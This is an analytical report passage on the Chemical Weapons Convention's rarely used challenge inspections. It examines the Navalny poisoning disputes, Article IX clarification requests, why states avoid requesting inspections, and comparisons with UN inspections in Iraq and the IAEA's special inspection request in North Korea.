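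In this case the victim had left the country where the attack took place, so experts visiting Germany could collect medical evidence but could not examine the hotel in Tomsk where he had stayed. On 1 October Russia asked the OPCW to send experts to work with its own. The OPCW (2020) replied the next day that it could deploy a team at short notice, and asked for further details.

Russia and the OPCW never agreed on terms for a visit. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) describes a stalemate after Russia refused the OPCW's conditions. Russia wanted OPCW and Russian specialists to examine Navalny's remaining samples together, with OPCW equipment, at a laboratory in St Petersburg. Western governments asked why Russia could not accept the standard terms. Russia replied that no standard terms existed and that the requesting state decides what kind of help it needs.

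Russia's argument about the text had some merit, since paragraph 38(e) has no rules as detailed as those in Part X. But the OPCW had good reason to refuse an examination that it did not control. A technical assistance visit has no equivalent of the 108-hour deadline for access, so the dispute could continue indefinitely, and in this case it kept the experts out altogether.

### How an answer can be punctual and empty

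The Navalny case also became the main practical test of clarification requests. Under paragraph 2 of Article IX, a state with doubts may ask another state directly, and that state must reply within ten days with enough information to resolve them. Paragraph 4 lets the asking state go through the Executive Council instead.

| Request | From and to | Reply | What the asking side did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
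| 23 September 2020 | Russia to Germany | 2 October 2020 | Called the reply unsatisfactory |
| 5 October 2021 | 45 states to Russia | 7 October 2021 | Said that none of the four questions had an answer |
| 7 October 2021 | Russia to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain | 18 October 2021 | Called the replies "bereft of substance" |
| 5 March 2026 | Five European states to Russia, through the Council | 13 March 2026 | Sent a further letter on 4 May |

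Russia made the first of these requests. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reported that Russia wanted Germany's test results and samples. A year later, Britain submitted four questions on behalf of 45 states, asking what Russia had done about Navalny's poisoning, what its investigations had found, what it would do next and how its talks with the OPCW stood.

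Meier and Kelle point out that the 45 states chose mild wording. The states asked, in effect, whether Russia had enforced the ban at home, as Article VII requires, without accusing it of running a weapons programme. This let Russia cooperate without admitting anything. The Hill's *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021) called the questions weak and predicted that they would not hold Russia to account.

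Russia replied in two days, with 231 pages of enclosures. Its Permanent Representation to the OPCW had the organisation publish the reply in *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021). Quinn describes the enclosures as mostly official correspondence between Germany, Russia and the OPCW. Meier and Kelle also found among them news articles and parliamentary questions from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Russia attached its own questions for the Western governments and demanded answers by 16 October.

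Russia replied sooner than it had to, but the UK delegation to the OPCW (2021) said that the reply "made no attempt to answer the four questions" and was not sufficient to resolve the matter. Britain also rejected Russia's explanation that it could not investigate without foreign evidence, since Russian doctors had treated Navalny and could have kept samples.

Russia applied the same standard to its accusers. Germany, France, Sweden and Britain answered its questions on 18 October. Russia assessed their replies on 2 November in a second *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), from its Permanent Representation to the OPCW. It accepted that the replies were on time but complained that they left its main questions open. It wanted the exact composition of the poison, the name of a person on Navalny's medical flight, and access to Maria Pevchikh, a colleague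 of Navalny's who had carried a water bottle from his hotel to Berlin.

This complaint was partly fair. At Germany's insistence, the public version of the OPCW's report left out the chemical's formula, and Germany then referred Russia back to the OPCW for it. A government might reasonably withhold a nerve agent's formula, but the omission made the finding harder for outsiders to check. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) records Germany's view that it had given Russia "fully sufficient information" to start an investigation.

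The missing formula doesn't excuse Russia's reply, though. Russia could have described what its police had done, whom they had interviewed and what they had found without knowing the composition of a sample in Berlin. It did say that the Interior Ministry was holding a preliminary inquiry, which partly addresses the question about steps taken. But the reply fell far short of explaining how the information resolved the other states' doubts.

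The questioned state can therefore easily meet the formal duty to reply within ten days. Anyone can check the date of the reply, but at this stage no neutral body decides whether its contents are sufficient. The questioned state can send many documents, ask its own questions and say that it has complied. The asking state can only reject the answer or take the matter further.

Under the later steps in Article IX, states can ask the Council to obtain more information, and the Director-General can set up a group of experts to examine the data. The Council can then hold a special session, and after 60 days a state can seek a special session of the Conference. Each step adds political pressure, but none gives inspectors a right to enter the accused state. In late 2021 the governments mostly issued statements instead, including one that Bulgaria delivered for 55 states.

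### The second Navalny accusation

Navalny returned to Russia in 2021 and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, after analysing samples from his remains, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs. Russia wanted to see the data, according to Reuters' *Russia tells European nations who accuse it of poisoning Navalny* (2026). It also argued that epibatidine fell outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

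The Director-General rejected the legal argument because a toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. He did not rule on who had killed Navalny.

The five governments then asked Russia for clarification through the Council on 5 March 2026. The charge was much harsher than in 2021. Speaking for Germany, Korczynski (2026) told the Council in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian weapons programme, in addition to Novichok. The toxin alone cannot prove a programme on the scale that word suggests, because a state could obtain enough poison for one murder from a small laboratory.

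Russia replied on 13 March, again before the deadline. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France returned to the exchange on 4 May. In July, according to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026), the Russian ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected claims that his country would not cooperate. He insisted that it provided all clarifications on time, which was the part of the duty that Russia could most easily prove.

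FDD (2026), an American think tank, urged the five governments to request a technical assistance visit to verify their claims. That would be worthwhile because OPCW laboratories could test the samples independently and so answer some of Russia's objections. But the visit would not let anyone inspect the prison, question its staff or look for the laboratory that made the toxin.

### The American finding against Sudan

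In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The United States made the finding under a domestic sanctions law and published little evidence. Sudan denied the charge and set up a national committee to investigate. A committee that answers to the accused government can collect useful facts, but other states have little reason to rely on its conclusion unless they can check its work.

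By March 2026 the Director-General had reported that the parties had held a dialogue under Article IX, within the Council's purview. He had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for the OPCW to do more. A government's finding had been denied, and no OPCW inspection was reported to have tested the finding or the denial.

The United States could have requested a challenge inspection as soon as it could name a site, and weak evidence would not have prevented the inspection.

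### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using chemical weapons in their war, and the number of allegations is still growing. Ukraine has relied on technical assistance visits, and by March 2026 the OPCW had carried out three and published the reports at Ukraine's request. The OPCW confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained the riot control agent CS, a form of tear gas. Police may use CS, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Germany also accuses Russia of routinely using chloropicrin, a choking agent.

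The reports support Ukraine's claim that somebody brought CS to the front. They do not by themselves identify who used it. The Director-General has stressed that the Secretariat has a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria, and the member states would have to decide separately to extend it to other countries. For now, the OPCW helps Ukraine conduct its own investigations. Ukraine controls the places where its soldiers say they came under attack, but the experts have no comparable access to Russian depots or units.

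Russia first sent diplomatic notes. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency, reports about 40 of them in three years. On 7 July 2025 Russia also asked for a technical assistance visit to its territory. The Secretariat discussed legal and technical aspects of the request with Russian diplomats and held consultations in November 2025, but no visit followed.

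Tarabrin blames Western pressure. In Vesti's *Постпред России* (September 2026), he argued that the OPCW was delaying because its experts would inevitably confirm Ukrainian use. In November he hoped that the visit would take place in 2027. Popov's *Тарабрин заявил, что Россия ожидает визит специалистов ОЗХО в 2027 году* (2026) summarises an interview in which he acknowledged that the two sides still had to settle organisational and practical questions, including some about the Secretariat's internal procedures. Talks were continuing on 25 November, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026).

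Unsettled procedures are enough to explain some delay, particularly after the failed talks of 2020, so the delay is not good evidence for Tarabrin's account. It also does not prove that Russia is acting in bad faith. If the experts do go, they can analyse samples that Russia shows them, much as they have done for Ukraine.

They would not be able to test Russia's larger claim that Ukraine has a system for producing toxic substances, because the alleged production is in Ukraine, where an invitation from Moscow gives nobody the right to inspect. Both countries are States Parties, so each could demand a challenge inspection of the other, but each has preferred to invite experts to examine evidence it already holds.

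The table lists the access that OPCW inspectors obtained to the accused state's territory in each dispute.

| Accused state and charge | Main procedure | Access to the accused state's territory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran: undeclared weapons and agents | American statements | None because of the charge |
| United States: release of a crop pest | Consultation under the biological weapons treaty | None |
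| Syria until December 2024: hidden weapons and attacks | Declaration checks, fact-finding and attribution | Partial, and dependent on the government; the attribution team got no cooperation |
| Syria since December 2024: the old government's programme | The same three procedures | Wide, subject to security |
| Russia: Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018 | Technical assistance visits to Britain | None |
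| Russia: Navalny poisoning, 2020 | Technical assistance visit to Germany, then clarification requests | None; talks on a visit to Russia failed |
| Russia: Navalny's death, 2024 | Clarification request through the Council | None |
| Sudan: use in 2024 | American finding, then dialogue under Article IX | None reported by March 2026 |
| Russia: use in Ukraine | Technical assistance visits to Ukraine | None |
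| Ukraine: use against Russian forces, and production | Russian notes and a request for a visit to Russia | None on the basis of Russia's charge |

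## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In 1992, some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. At that rate, governments would have made 15 to 20 requests by the spring of 2002. Mathews, who recalls the forecast in Thakur and Haru's volume, gives no basis for it, so it may have been a poor guess about how often governments would suspect one another. But suspicion turned out to be common, so it is still odd that none of the accusers ever requested an inspection.

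Governments seldom say publicly why they have not requested a challenge inspection. Most explanations come from lawyers and arms control specialists, who infer governments' motives from their actions. Asada offers several explanations, but they mostly concern the United States and don't fully explain why the other States Parties have not requested one.

### Deterrence and private consultation

Deterrence is probably not the main reason no state has requested a challenge inspection, although it is the most favourable explanation and Asada regards it as the main purpose of the right to request one. If it were the main reason, serious accusations would be rare and usually prove false. But they have been fairly common, and new authorities in both Libya and Syria disclosed chemical munitions that their predecessors had hidden. Deterrence may have prevented other breaches, but it cannot explain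 why no state asked to inspect Syria.

Private consultation is probably a bigger reason for the lack of requests. At the 2003 review conference, the United States reported using the treaty's consultation provisions many times, often with great success, and Britain said it had used them too. According to Mathews, states used these talks to clarify the information in one another's declarations. A factory missing from a declaration may be an honest oversight, which a government can correct without admitting wrongdoing. Outsiders cannot count the doubts that governments settled this way because the talks are private.

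Consultation is a weaker explanation for the lack of requests where suspicions were most serious. At the same conference, Stephen Rademaker, an American official, said that Iran already had stocks of blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. The United States also named Sudan. If it had consulted either government, the talks had not removed its doubts, and an inspection would have been the natural next step.

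### What a request could cost the accuser

A request goes to all 41 governments on the Executive Council, and Asada and Tucker both think accusers worry about revealing their intelligence sources. If that worry were decisive, governments should be more willing to request an inspection once their information is public. In April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden reports that Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross asked why the United States did not request inspectors if its intelligence was good enough to choose the targets.

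Syria learned from the strike which sites the allies had identified, much as it would have from a request. The allies did not have to explain how they had identified the sites, so secrecy may still have played some part in their not requesting an inspection. Secrecy better explains cases in which the accuser has never named a site.

A state may also hold back because it expects the state it accuses to request an inspection in return. Asada thinks this matters to the United States, because a retaliatory request could force a president to choose between admitting inspectors to a secret site and breaking the Convention by refusing them. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, the Iranian delegation denied the charge and accused the United States of violations, citing the US implementing law among other things. In 2021, Russia similarly answered questions about Navalny with questions of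 its own.

The fear of retaliation is realistic, but it should be weaker in countries with fewer secrets to protect. Cuba is presumably one of them. According to Tucker, it has accused the United States of breaching the Convention at the Guantánamo Bay base, yet it has never asked for an inspection there.

Even a politely worded request may come across as a hostile act. South Africa's delegate wrote in 2000 that making one amounted to telling another state, "I am pretty sure you are cheating". A government that wants good relations with the accused state, or its help on another matter, has reason to avoid that. Asada suspects that such concerns influenced the United States. They can hardly explain why neither Russia nor Ukraine has made a request, since the two are at war and accuse each other of chemical attacks.

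### Low expectations of the result

Asada's first reason is that the public may mistake an inspection that finds nothing for proof of innocence. The accuser would then find it harder to justify acting alone against the accused state, so it might prefer to leave that state under suspicion. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, voiced a similar worry about investigations of alleged chemical weapons use in Syria. If the OPCW found nothing, she said, Russia could use that to discredit the organisation. Greengarden does not think this risk justifies forgoing an investigation, and argues that investigating would probably add to the OPCW's credibility.

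Inspections at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus came close to testing this worry. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with access to every building and room. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria to expect inspectors on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and the team arrived on 25 February but did not inspect all areas. Two inspections, the later in November 2017, found no scheduled chemicals in the samples and no activity that conflicted with the Convention.

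Five months later, the allies bombed Barzah and two other sites. Scientists who had worked at Barzah said it had been making medicines. The clean inspection results did not prevent the strike, but they did help the Syrian government. Even Greengarden, who suspects that Syria may have moved evidence during the five-week delay, finds the choice of target hard to understand. A powerful accuser can apparently disregard a clean result if it is willing to look less credible. These were not challenge inspections, however, and an accuser might be more embarrassed if an inspection it had itself requested found nothing.

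Accusers may also expect the other side to keep inspectors out of the building that holds the evidence. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought a violator would do so because refusing access would be less damaging than being caught. The Assad government's experience supports their view. It refused to cooperate with the OPCW's attribution team, and the member states eventually penalized it by suspending Syria's voting rights.

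A weakness of this explanation is that an accuser that expected a refusal could still gain something by requesting an inspection. The refusal would be a visible breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, and the inspectors would report it to every State Party. Perhaps governments doubt that a finding of poor cooperation would persuade anyone who did not already believe the accusation.

Doubt that an inspection would prove a violation probably explains more decisions not to request one than any other factor. It applies to Iran, Russia and Sudan, and it makes the other risks harder to accept. A government might risk exposing an intelligence source or provoking a retaliatory inspection for a good chance of proving its case, but not for a few days of ambiguous findings. This explanation is an inference about motives, and private consultation may still have resolved a larger number of minor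 compliance concerns.

### Procedures better suited to use in war

When someone has already used chemical weapons, governments have had easier options than a challenge inspection. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) describes how they repeatedly created new bodies for Syria instead of using the treaty's own procedures. The Fact-Finding Mission did not require an accusation by another state. The Syrian government agreed to it, and the Secretariat relied on the Director-General's general authority to uphold the Convention, without citing a particular article as the legal basis.

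The UN Secretary-General has a separate procedure for investigating alleged use, which now mainly covers states outside the Convention. Bertha counts three investigations under it, concerning Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and Syria in 2013. In each case, a state requested an investigation on its own territory. Britain, Germany and Ukraine also requested the technical assistance visits they received. Governments seem much more willing to invite investigators to their own territory than to request an investigation of another state.

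Using an alternative to a challenge inspection is often sensible after an attack, since most of the evidence is where the attack took place. But the alternatives do not give inspectors access to a suspected factory or store without the state's consent. They therefore help to explain why no state requested a challenge inspection after particular attacks in Syria or Ukraine, but do little to explain why none has requested one over Iran's alleged stocks or Russia's alleged Novichok programme.

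### The last-resort dispute

States Parties also disagree about when a request is proper. In 2000 several governments set out their views in *Synthesis*, an OPCW publication. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become more routine over time because it thought they would be a better deterrent if governments used them regularly where they had serious concerns. India objected that nobody could treat entering another's house as "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". It accepted the right to request an inspection but thought frequent use would be dangerous until states had dealt with the potential for abuse.

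The disagreement came up again at the 2003 review conference. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement and China, Malaysia's ambassador called for challenge inspection to be a last resort, within a process of consultation and fact-finding. The British minister Denis MacShane replied in effect that Britain would not wait for consultations if its concerns were serious and urgent enough. The European Union also stressed deterrence, which it believed required states to be able to request an inspection at any time. The conference could not agree, and its final document emphasised the importance of challenge inspections and then repeated the treaty's wording.

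Asada and Mathews both read that wording as Britain does, though Asada sees some legitimacy in the other view. One reasonable argument for that view is that states with large intelligence services would probably make most of the requests, and weaker states would receive many of them.

The view that challenge inspections are a last resort gives governments a further reason not to request them. If an inspection may be requested only when everything else has failed, a request implies that the requesting government has given up on the accused state, which makes the request more insulting. Regular use would make requests less insulting, but some government would have to make the first one.

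Later writers have taken both positions. Bertha describes challenge inspections as the last resort of the treaty's verification system. Greengarden, writing the year before, argued that the right to request one will deter states only if others show they are willing to use it. Britain opposed the last-resort view, but its practice since 2003 has been closer to it. It asked for technical assistance after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury and joined a clarification request over Navalny's poisoning. It did not seek an immediate inspection in either case, though it may have had no site to name.

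The United States has also defended the right to request a challenge inspection without using it. In January 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern, and rejected the idea that a request was an abuse of political power. In April 2003 the United States accused Iran at the review conference but did not request an inspection.

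### Whether an unused right still deters

According to Tucker, some officials and analysts already feared by 2002 that challenge inspections would lose all political credibility, and therefore their power to deter, unless a state requested one soon. Asada thinks governments' open accusations damage the system when no state requests an inspection. Bertha, by contrast, thinks the right to request one could still deter violations just by existing, though probably less as time passes.

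A little arithmetic helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose that a government would gain G from a secret weapons programme and lose L if inspectors exposed it. Let q be the chance that another state requests an inspection of the right site, and d the chance that the inspectors then find the evidence. The right deters the government if

q × d × L > G.

The long disuse of the right is mainly evidence about q, the chance that a state will request an inspection when it has a good opportunity. If a state has let n such opportunities pass without a request, and nothing else is known about its willingness, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of a request at the next one at 1/(n + 2). That chance is 33% after one missed opportunity and about 8% after ten. The rule also applies roughly to the States Parties as a group.

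The value of d used here is one-third, the chance of finding a single incriminating room in the workshop's laboratory. With q at 33%, the right to request an inspection deters if the government would lose more than nine times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain. With q at 8%, the loss would have to be more than 36 times the gain. These figures are only illustrations, since real opportunities differ a great deal, but the ratio needed for deterrence depends heavily on how many times a state could sensibly have requested an inspection and did not.

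The absence of requests does not show whether the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations. There would be no requests if the right deterred every violator, but also if everyone had stopped taking it seriously, or if most governments did not want chemical weapons anyway, which is probably true of most of the 193 States Parties. The public record is also incomplete. An accusation in a speech may have rested on good intelligence about a particular building or on very little, and private talks may have settled a case that looked abandoned from outside. A government that considered making chemical weapons and decided against it would have no reason to tell anyone.

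Syria is the clearest evidence against deterrence. Its government kept or made sarin even though the Council had given other states an easier way to send inspectors than a challenge inspection. But the Assad government was fighting for survival with Russian protection, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how governments with more to lose would act. Bertha finds no documents explaining why no state used the easier procedure. Either no state named a site, the Director-General declined to act, or the members thought that consultations were still under way.

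Documents from inside a violator's programme would be more informative than further years without a request. The 50,000 pages that the new Syrian authorities handed over in January 2026 might show whether officials ever planned for a challenge inspection and whether the possibility of one changed what they did. Documents from the accusing governments could show which requests they considered and why they dropped them.

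Disuse has probably weakened the deterrent considerably but not yet destroyed it. A violator cannot be sure that no other State Party will ever request a challenge inspection, and it could hardly count on the Council to stop one. If the deterrent disappeared, other inspections would not fully replace it. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, quotes a 2003 warning from the OPCW's scientific advisers that its inspections, except perhaps challenge inspections, could not detect the misuse of chemicals outside the schedules.

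### Proposals to revive the right

According to a book review from NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat argue that the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, should have used challenge and special inspections against suspect states. The reviewer responds that this may go beyond what member states want. A more basic problem for the OPCW is that only a State Party can request a challenge inspection.

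Most proposals try to let a state request an inspection without accusing another of a breach. In 1989 Britain suggested letting any state send the Secretariat's inspectors to a civil or military site in another state without such an accusation, to check for activities that the treaty prohibited or required the inspected state to declare. Developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. Former negotiators told Asada that part of the idea survives in the routine inspections of general organic chemical plants.

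South Africa proposed something similar in 2000. It wanted a purely technical inspection, between the routine and challenge types, for cases where a state was merely unsure what was happening at a site. Asada likes this idea and compares it to the IAEA's "complementary access", which lets inspectors resolve questions about a state's declarations without accusing it of anything.

Getting states to agree is difficult. Removing the statement of concern from a challenge request would require amending the Convention. A separate agreement would add to the inspections chemical companies already receive, and Asada sees nothing the agreement's supporters could offer in return.

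Asada therefore suggests that a government request a challenge inspection in a friendly country. Article IX allows an inspection to clarify "any questions" about possible non-compliance, and Asada thinks these could include technical questions. Asada admits that such a request might look irregular, but hopes that other states would copy it and that requests would gradually become less dramatic.

This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, because it needs only one willing accuser and one willing host. It would give the OPCW experience of a real request, including the Council deadline and the final report. It would show less about how a hostile government would behave. The treaty requires a genuine concern, so opponents could call the request an abuse. The two governments would therefore need to choose a question they could not already answer.

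Greengarden more boldly urged the United States and its allies to request an inspection in Syria, but the fall of the Assad government has since made that proposal outdated. A similar request elsewhere would do more to restore the deterrent than a friendly one, because other potential violators would see a state use the right against an unwilling government, but it would also carry a greater risk of public failure.

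That risk grows with time. Bertha expects the first challenge inspection to attract enormous political and media attention, and thinks expectations will rise the longer states wait. Tucker warns that a badly run first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility, and that even a well-run one might find only a pattern of discrepancies pointing strongly to a breach. The workshop's advice to promise no more than a clarification would limit the damage, because a clean or ambiguous result would then be less of a defeat for the accuser or a vindication for the accused.

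### Money and readiness

Lack of money cannot explain nearly three decades without a request, since governments made none when the OPCW was better funded either. It could still discourage a request now, because the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget for 2026, largely due to the American arrears that Deutsch reported. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, puts the total owed at about €20 million in Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). She said in November that she had ordered all branches of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027.

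The shortfall followed wider cuts in American funding. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In October, Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had credited the agencies concerned with advancing American national security. These cuts weaken the organisation that would have to investigate the accusations, many of which the United States has made.

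The budget already had little room for extra spending. It was €75.7 million in 2005 and has grown by less than 10% in the 21 years since, well below inflation. The inspectorate has also shrunk, from about 180 inspectors in 2007 (Tucker) to about 100 in 2021 (Bertha). Much of that decline is reasonable, because in 2005 inspectors spent 15,519 working days watching the destruction of old weapons and only 2,651 at industrial plants, and the destruction of declared stocks was almost complete by 2021. But a team of 30, as in the Washington scenario, would have taken a sixth of the inspectors in 2007 and would take nearly a third of an inspectorate of 100.

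States can still request a challenge inspection while planned work is paused, and neither Article IX nor Part X lets the Director-General refuse one for lack of funds. The OPCW would have to find the money. In the 2002 scenario, it had no separate fund for challenge inspections, so it had to cut routine industry inspections to pay for the team. A requesting state could offer money or an aircraft, but the accused state might then question the team's independence.

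Training is probably more vulnerable than the inspection itself, because the OPCW can postpone a course or an exercise without breaking any deadline in the treaty. Most inspectors can serve for only seven years, so with steady turnover, a two-year halt in exercises would leave more than a quarter of them without any practice in a challenge inspection.

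## Inspections on suspicion carried out under other agreements

International inspectors have entered suspected weapons sites under several other agreements. The closest parallels to a challenge inspection come from Iraq, North Korea, the armies of Cold War Europe, and a short-lived arrangement on biological weapons between Russia, the United States and Britain. Unlike the hosts in practice inspections, some of these governments were hiding real violations.

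### Iraq and the duty to account for missing weapons

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Its Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to give them up along with its nuclear programme. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations. According to *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003), UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site in Iraq, and several at once. No state had to accuse Iraq of hiding something at a particular place, because the Council had already put the whole country under suspicion.

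The Council expected UNSCOM to confirm Iraq's declarations fairly quickly. But Iraq made false declarations and obstructed inspections. Sometimes inspectors waited at the front gate of a site while trucks carried banned equipment and papers out of the back. Iraq admitted only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected to Jordan, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. UNSCOM left in December 1998, and inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a successor body, UNMOVIC.

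Iraq also said that it had secretly destroyed many weapons itself in the summer of 1991. This was partly true but very hard to check. For example, Iraq claimed that 15 special missile warheads had reached a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM checked aerial photographs from 9 July and found no warheads or destruction in them. Other Iraqi accounts proved correct, but the inspectors had good reason to doubt those too because they had caught Iraq making false statements.

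By mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). But Iraq's own documents suggested that it had not accounted for some 1,000 tons of chemical agent. According to USINFO (2003), UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Council that it was Iraq's task to find the evidence, and that if the weapons did not exist, Iraq should present credible evidence of that. He also warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

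Blix gave Iraq the burden of producing evidence that it had complied, but would not infer guilt when Iraq failed to do so. The United States and Britain treated the gaps in Iraq's December 2002 declaration as a breach serious enough to justify military action, while most other governments regarded the declaration as a starting point for the inspectors to check and complete.

American intelligence analysts did infer guilt, estimating in October 2002 that Iraq had renewed its production of chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of them. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report on the intelligence failure, traces the error partly to how the analysts treated Iraq's record. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and not accounted for old stocks, so the analysts reasonably supposed that it still had chemical weapons. Over time this hypothesis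 "hardened into a presumption", and they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

Analysts then read contrary evidence as further deception. Iraq said that it had bought some high-strength aluminium tubes for rockets, and the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets it had declared in 1996. Most American agencies nevertheless thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. An accused state can hardly clear itself when analysts reason this way, because they count both its silence and its answers against it.

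The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpile. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

Iraq's failure to account for its weapons was therefore weak evidence that it still had them. The strength of such evidence depends on how often an innocent state would also fail. Suppose a government initially sees a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and a state hiding them would fail to give a convincing account 95% of the time. If an innocent state would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the probability of hidden weapons to about 90%. If the innocent state had destroyed its weapons in secret and would fail 80% of the time, the probability rises only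 to about 54%.

Iraq was probably closer to the second case. UNMOVIC's searches should also have counted as evidence. If its inspectors had an even chance of finding a stockpile of hundreds of tons, their failure to find one would have lowered the 54% to about 37%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Blix was right to be cautious even though Iraq had lied repeatedly.

An innocent state might also have a reason to leave others in doubt. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* found that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that senior Iraqi officials considered Iran their main enemy. The group also describes a wish to portray a strong military to deter threats. Iran would have learned from a complete and convincing account that Iraq had no chemical weapons left. This may help explain Iraq's behaviour, though habits of secrecy could also explain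 much of it.

Iraq had still breached its obligations by making false declarations and blocking inspectors, and these breaches were serious whether or not any weapons remained. But anyone who treats such a breach as proof of hidden weapons will sometimes be badly wrong, and in Iraq that mistake helped to make the case for a war.

Iraq had a harder task than a state facing a challenge inspection, because it had to account for everything it had made over many years, much of which no longer existed. A state accused over one factory mostly has to show what is there now. The difference is smaller if the accusation concerns a missing stockpile, because the state may have to prove that it destroyed the stockpile long ago.

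The inspectors in Iraq also had advantages that the OPCW would lack. They worked in the country for years, whereas a challenge inspection lasts days. Zanders and colleagues think that sanctions and the possibility of military force also helped them. UNMOVIC, which arrived under an explicit threat of "serious consequences", met no procedural obstruction. The threat probably helped the inspectors gain access, but it did not make governments believe their reports.

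### North Korea's refusal of a special inspection

The IAEA could ask for a special inspection in North Korea without an accusation from another government. Under its safeguards agreement with North Korea, which took effect in April 1992, it only had to decide that the information it had received was inadequate for its work. The agreement provided for consultations about access to additional sites. If the two sides disagreed and the IAEA's Board of Governors found access essential and urgent, the Board could call on North Korea to act without delay.

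The IAEA's suspicion came from its own measurements. North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990, but samples suggested it had done so several times. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix, then head of the agency, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match, which meant that another pair should exist somewhere. The IAEA could not tell from its analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, which would not be enough for a bomb, or to kilograms.

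Waste was the best place to look because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from a third party showed two possible waste stores at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. One was a building whose lower storey had been hidden by landscaping. IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992 but had seen only the upper floor, which contained military equipment. At the other site, the pictures showed that the ground was being covered with earth and planted with trees.

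The IAEA first proposed an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find less dramatic. When that failed, it formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993 and asked for permission to take samples at both sites. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the IAEA's use of a third party's intelligence and later cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

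The IAEA offered something close to managed access. It said a military label could not exempt a site from inspection, but it would discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. On 8 April, after the formal finding against North Korea, the IAEA repeated that it would consider such arrangements. The offer makes North Korea's refusal more suspicious, since a country hiding only ordinary military equipment could have covered it and let the inspectors sample the floor below.

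The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases this finding on the denial of access and says that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. It does not say that North Korea had made a weapon or diverted plutonium to one. This is what one would expect under a duty of conduct. The refusal was itself a breach, so the Board did not have to decide what was under the building.

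The refusal was also fairly good evidence of concealment, mainly because the samples, the satellite pictures and the landscaping already suggested it. On its own it would have been much weaker evidence, because a government that felt close to war might turn away inspectors who were using an enemy's satellite pictures, whatever the building contained. The refusal left open the most important question, whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms, which only samples could have helped to answer. Keeping that uncertainty harmed North Korea diplomatically, but its government may have thought this worthwhile.

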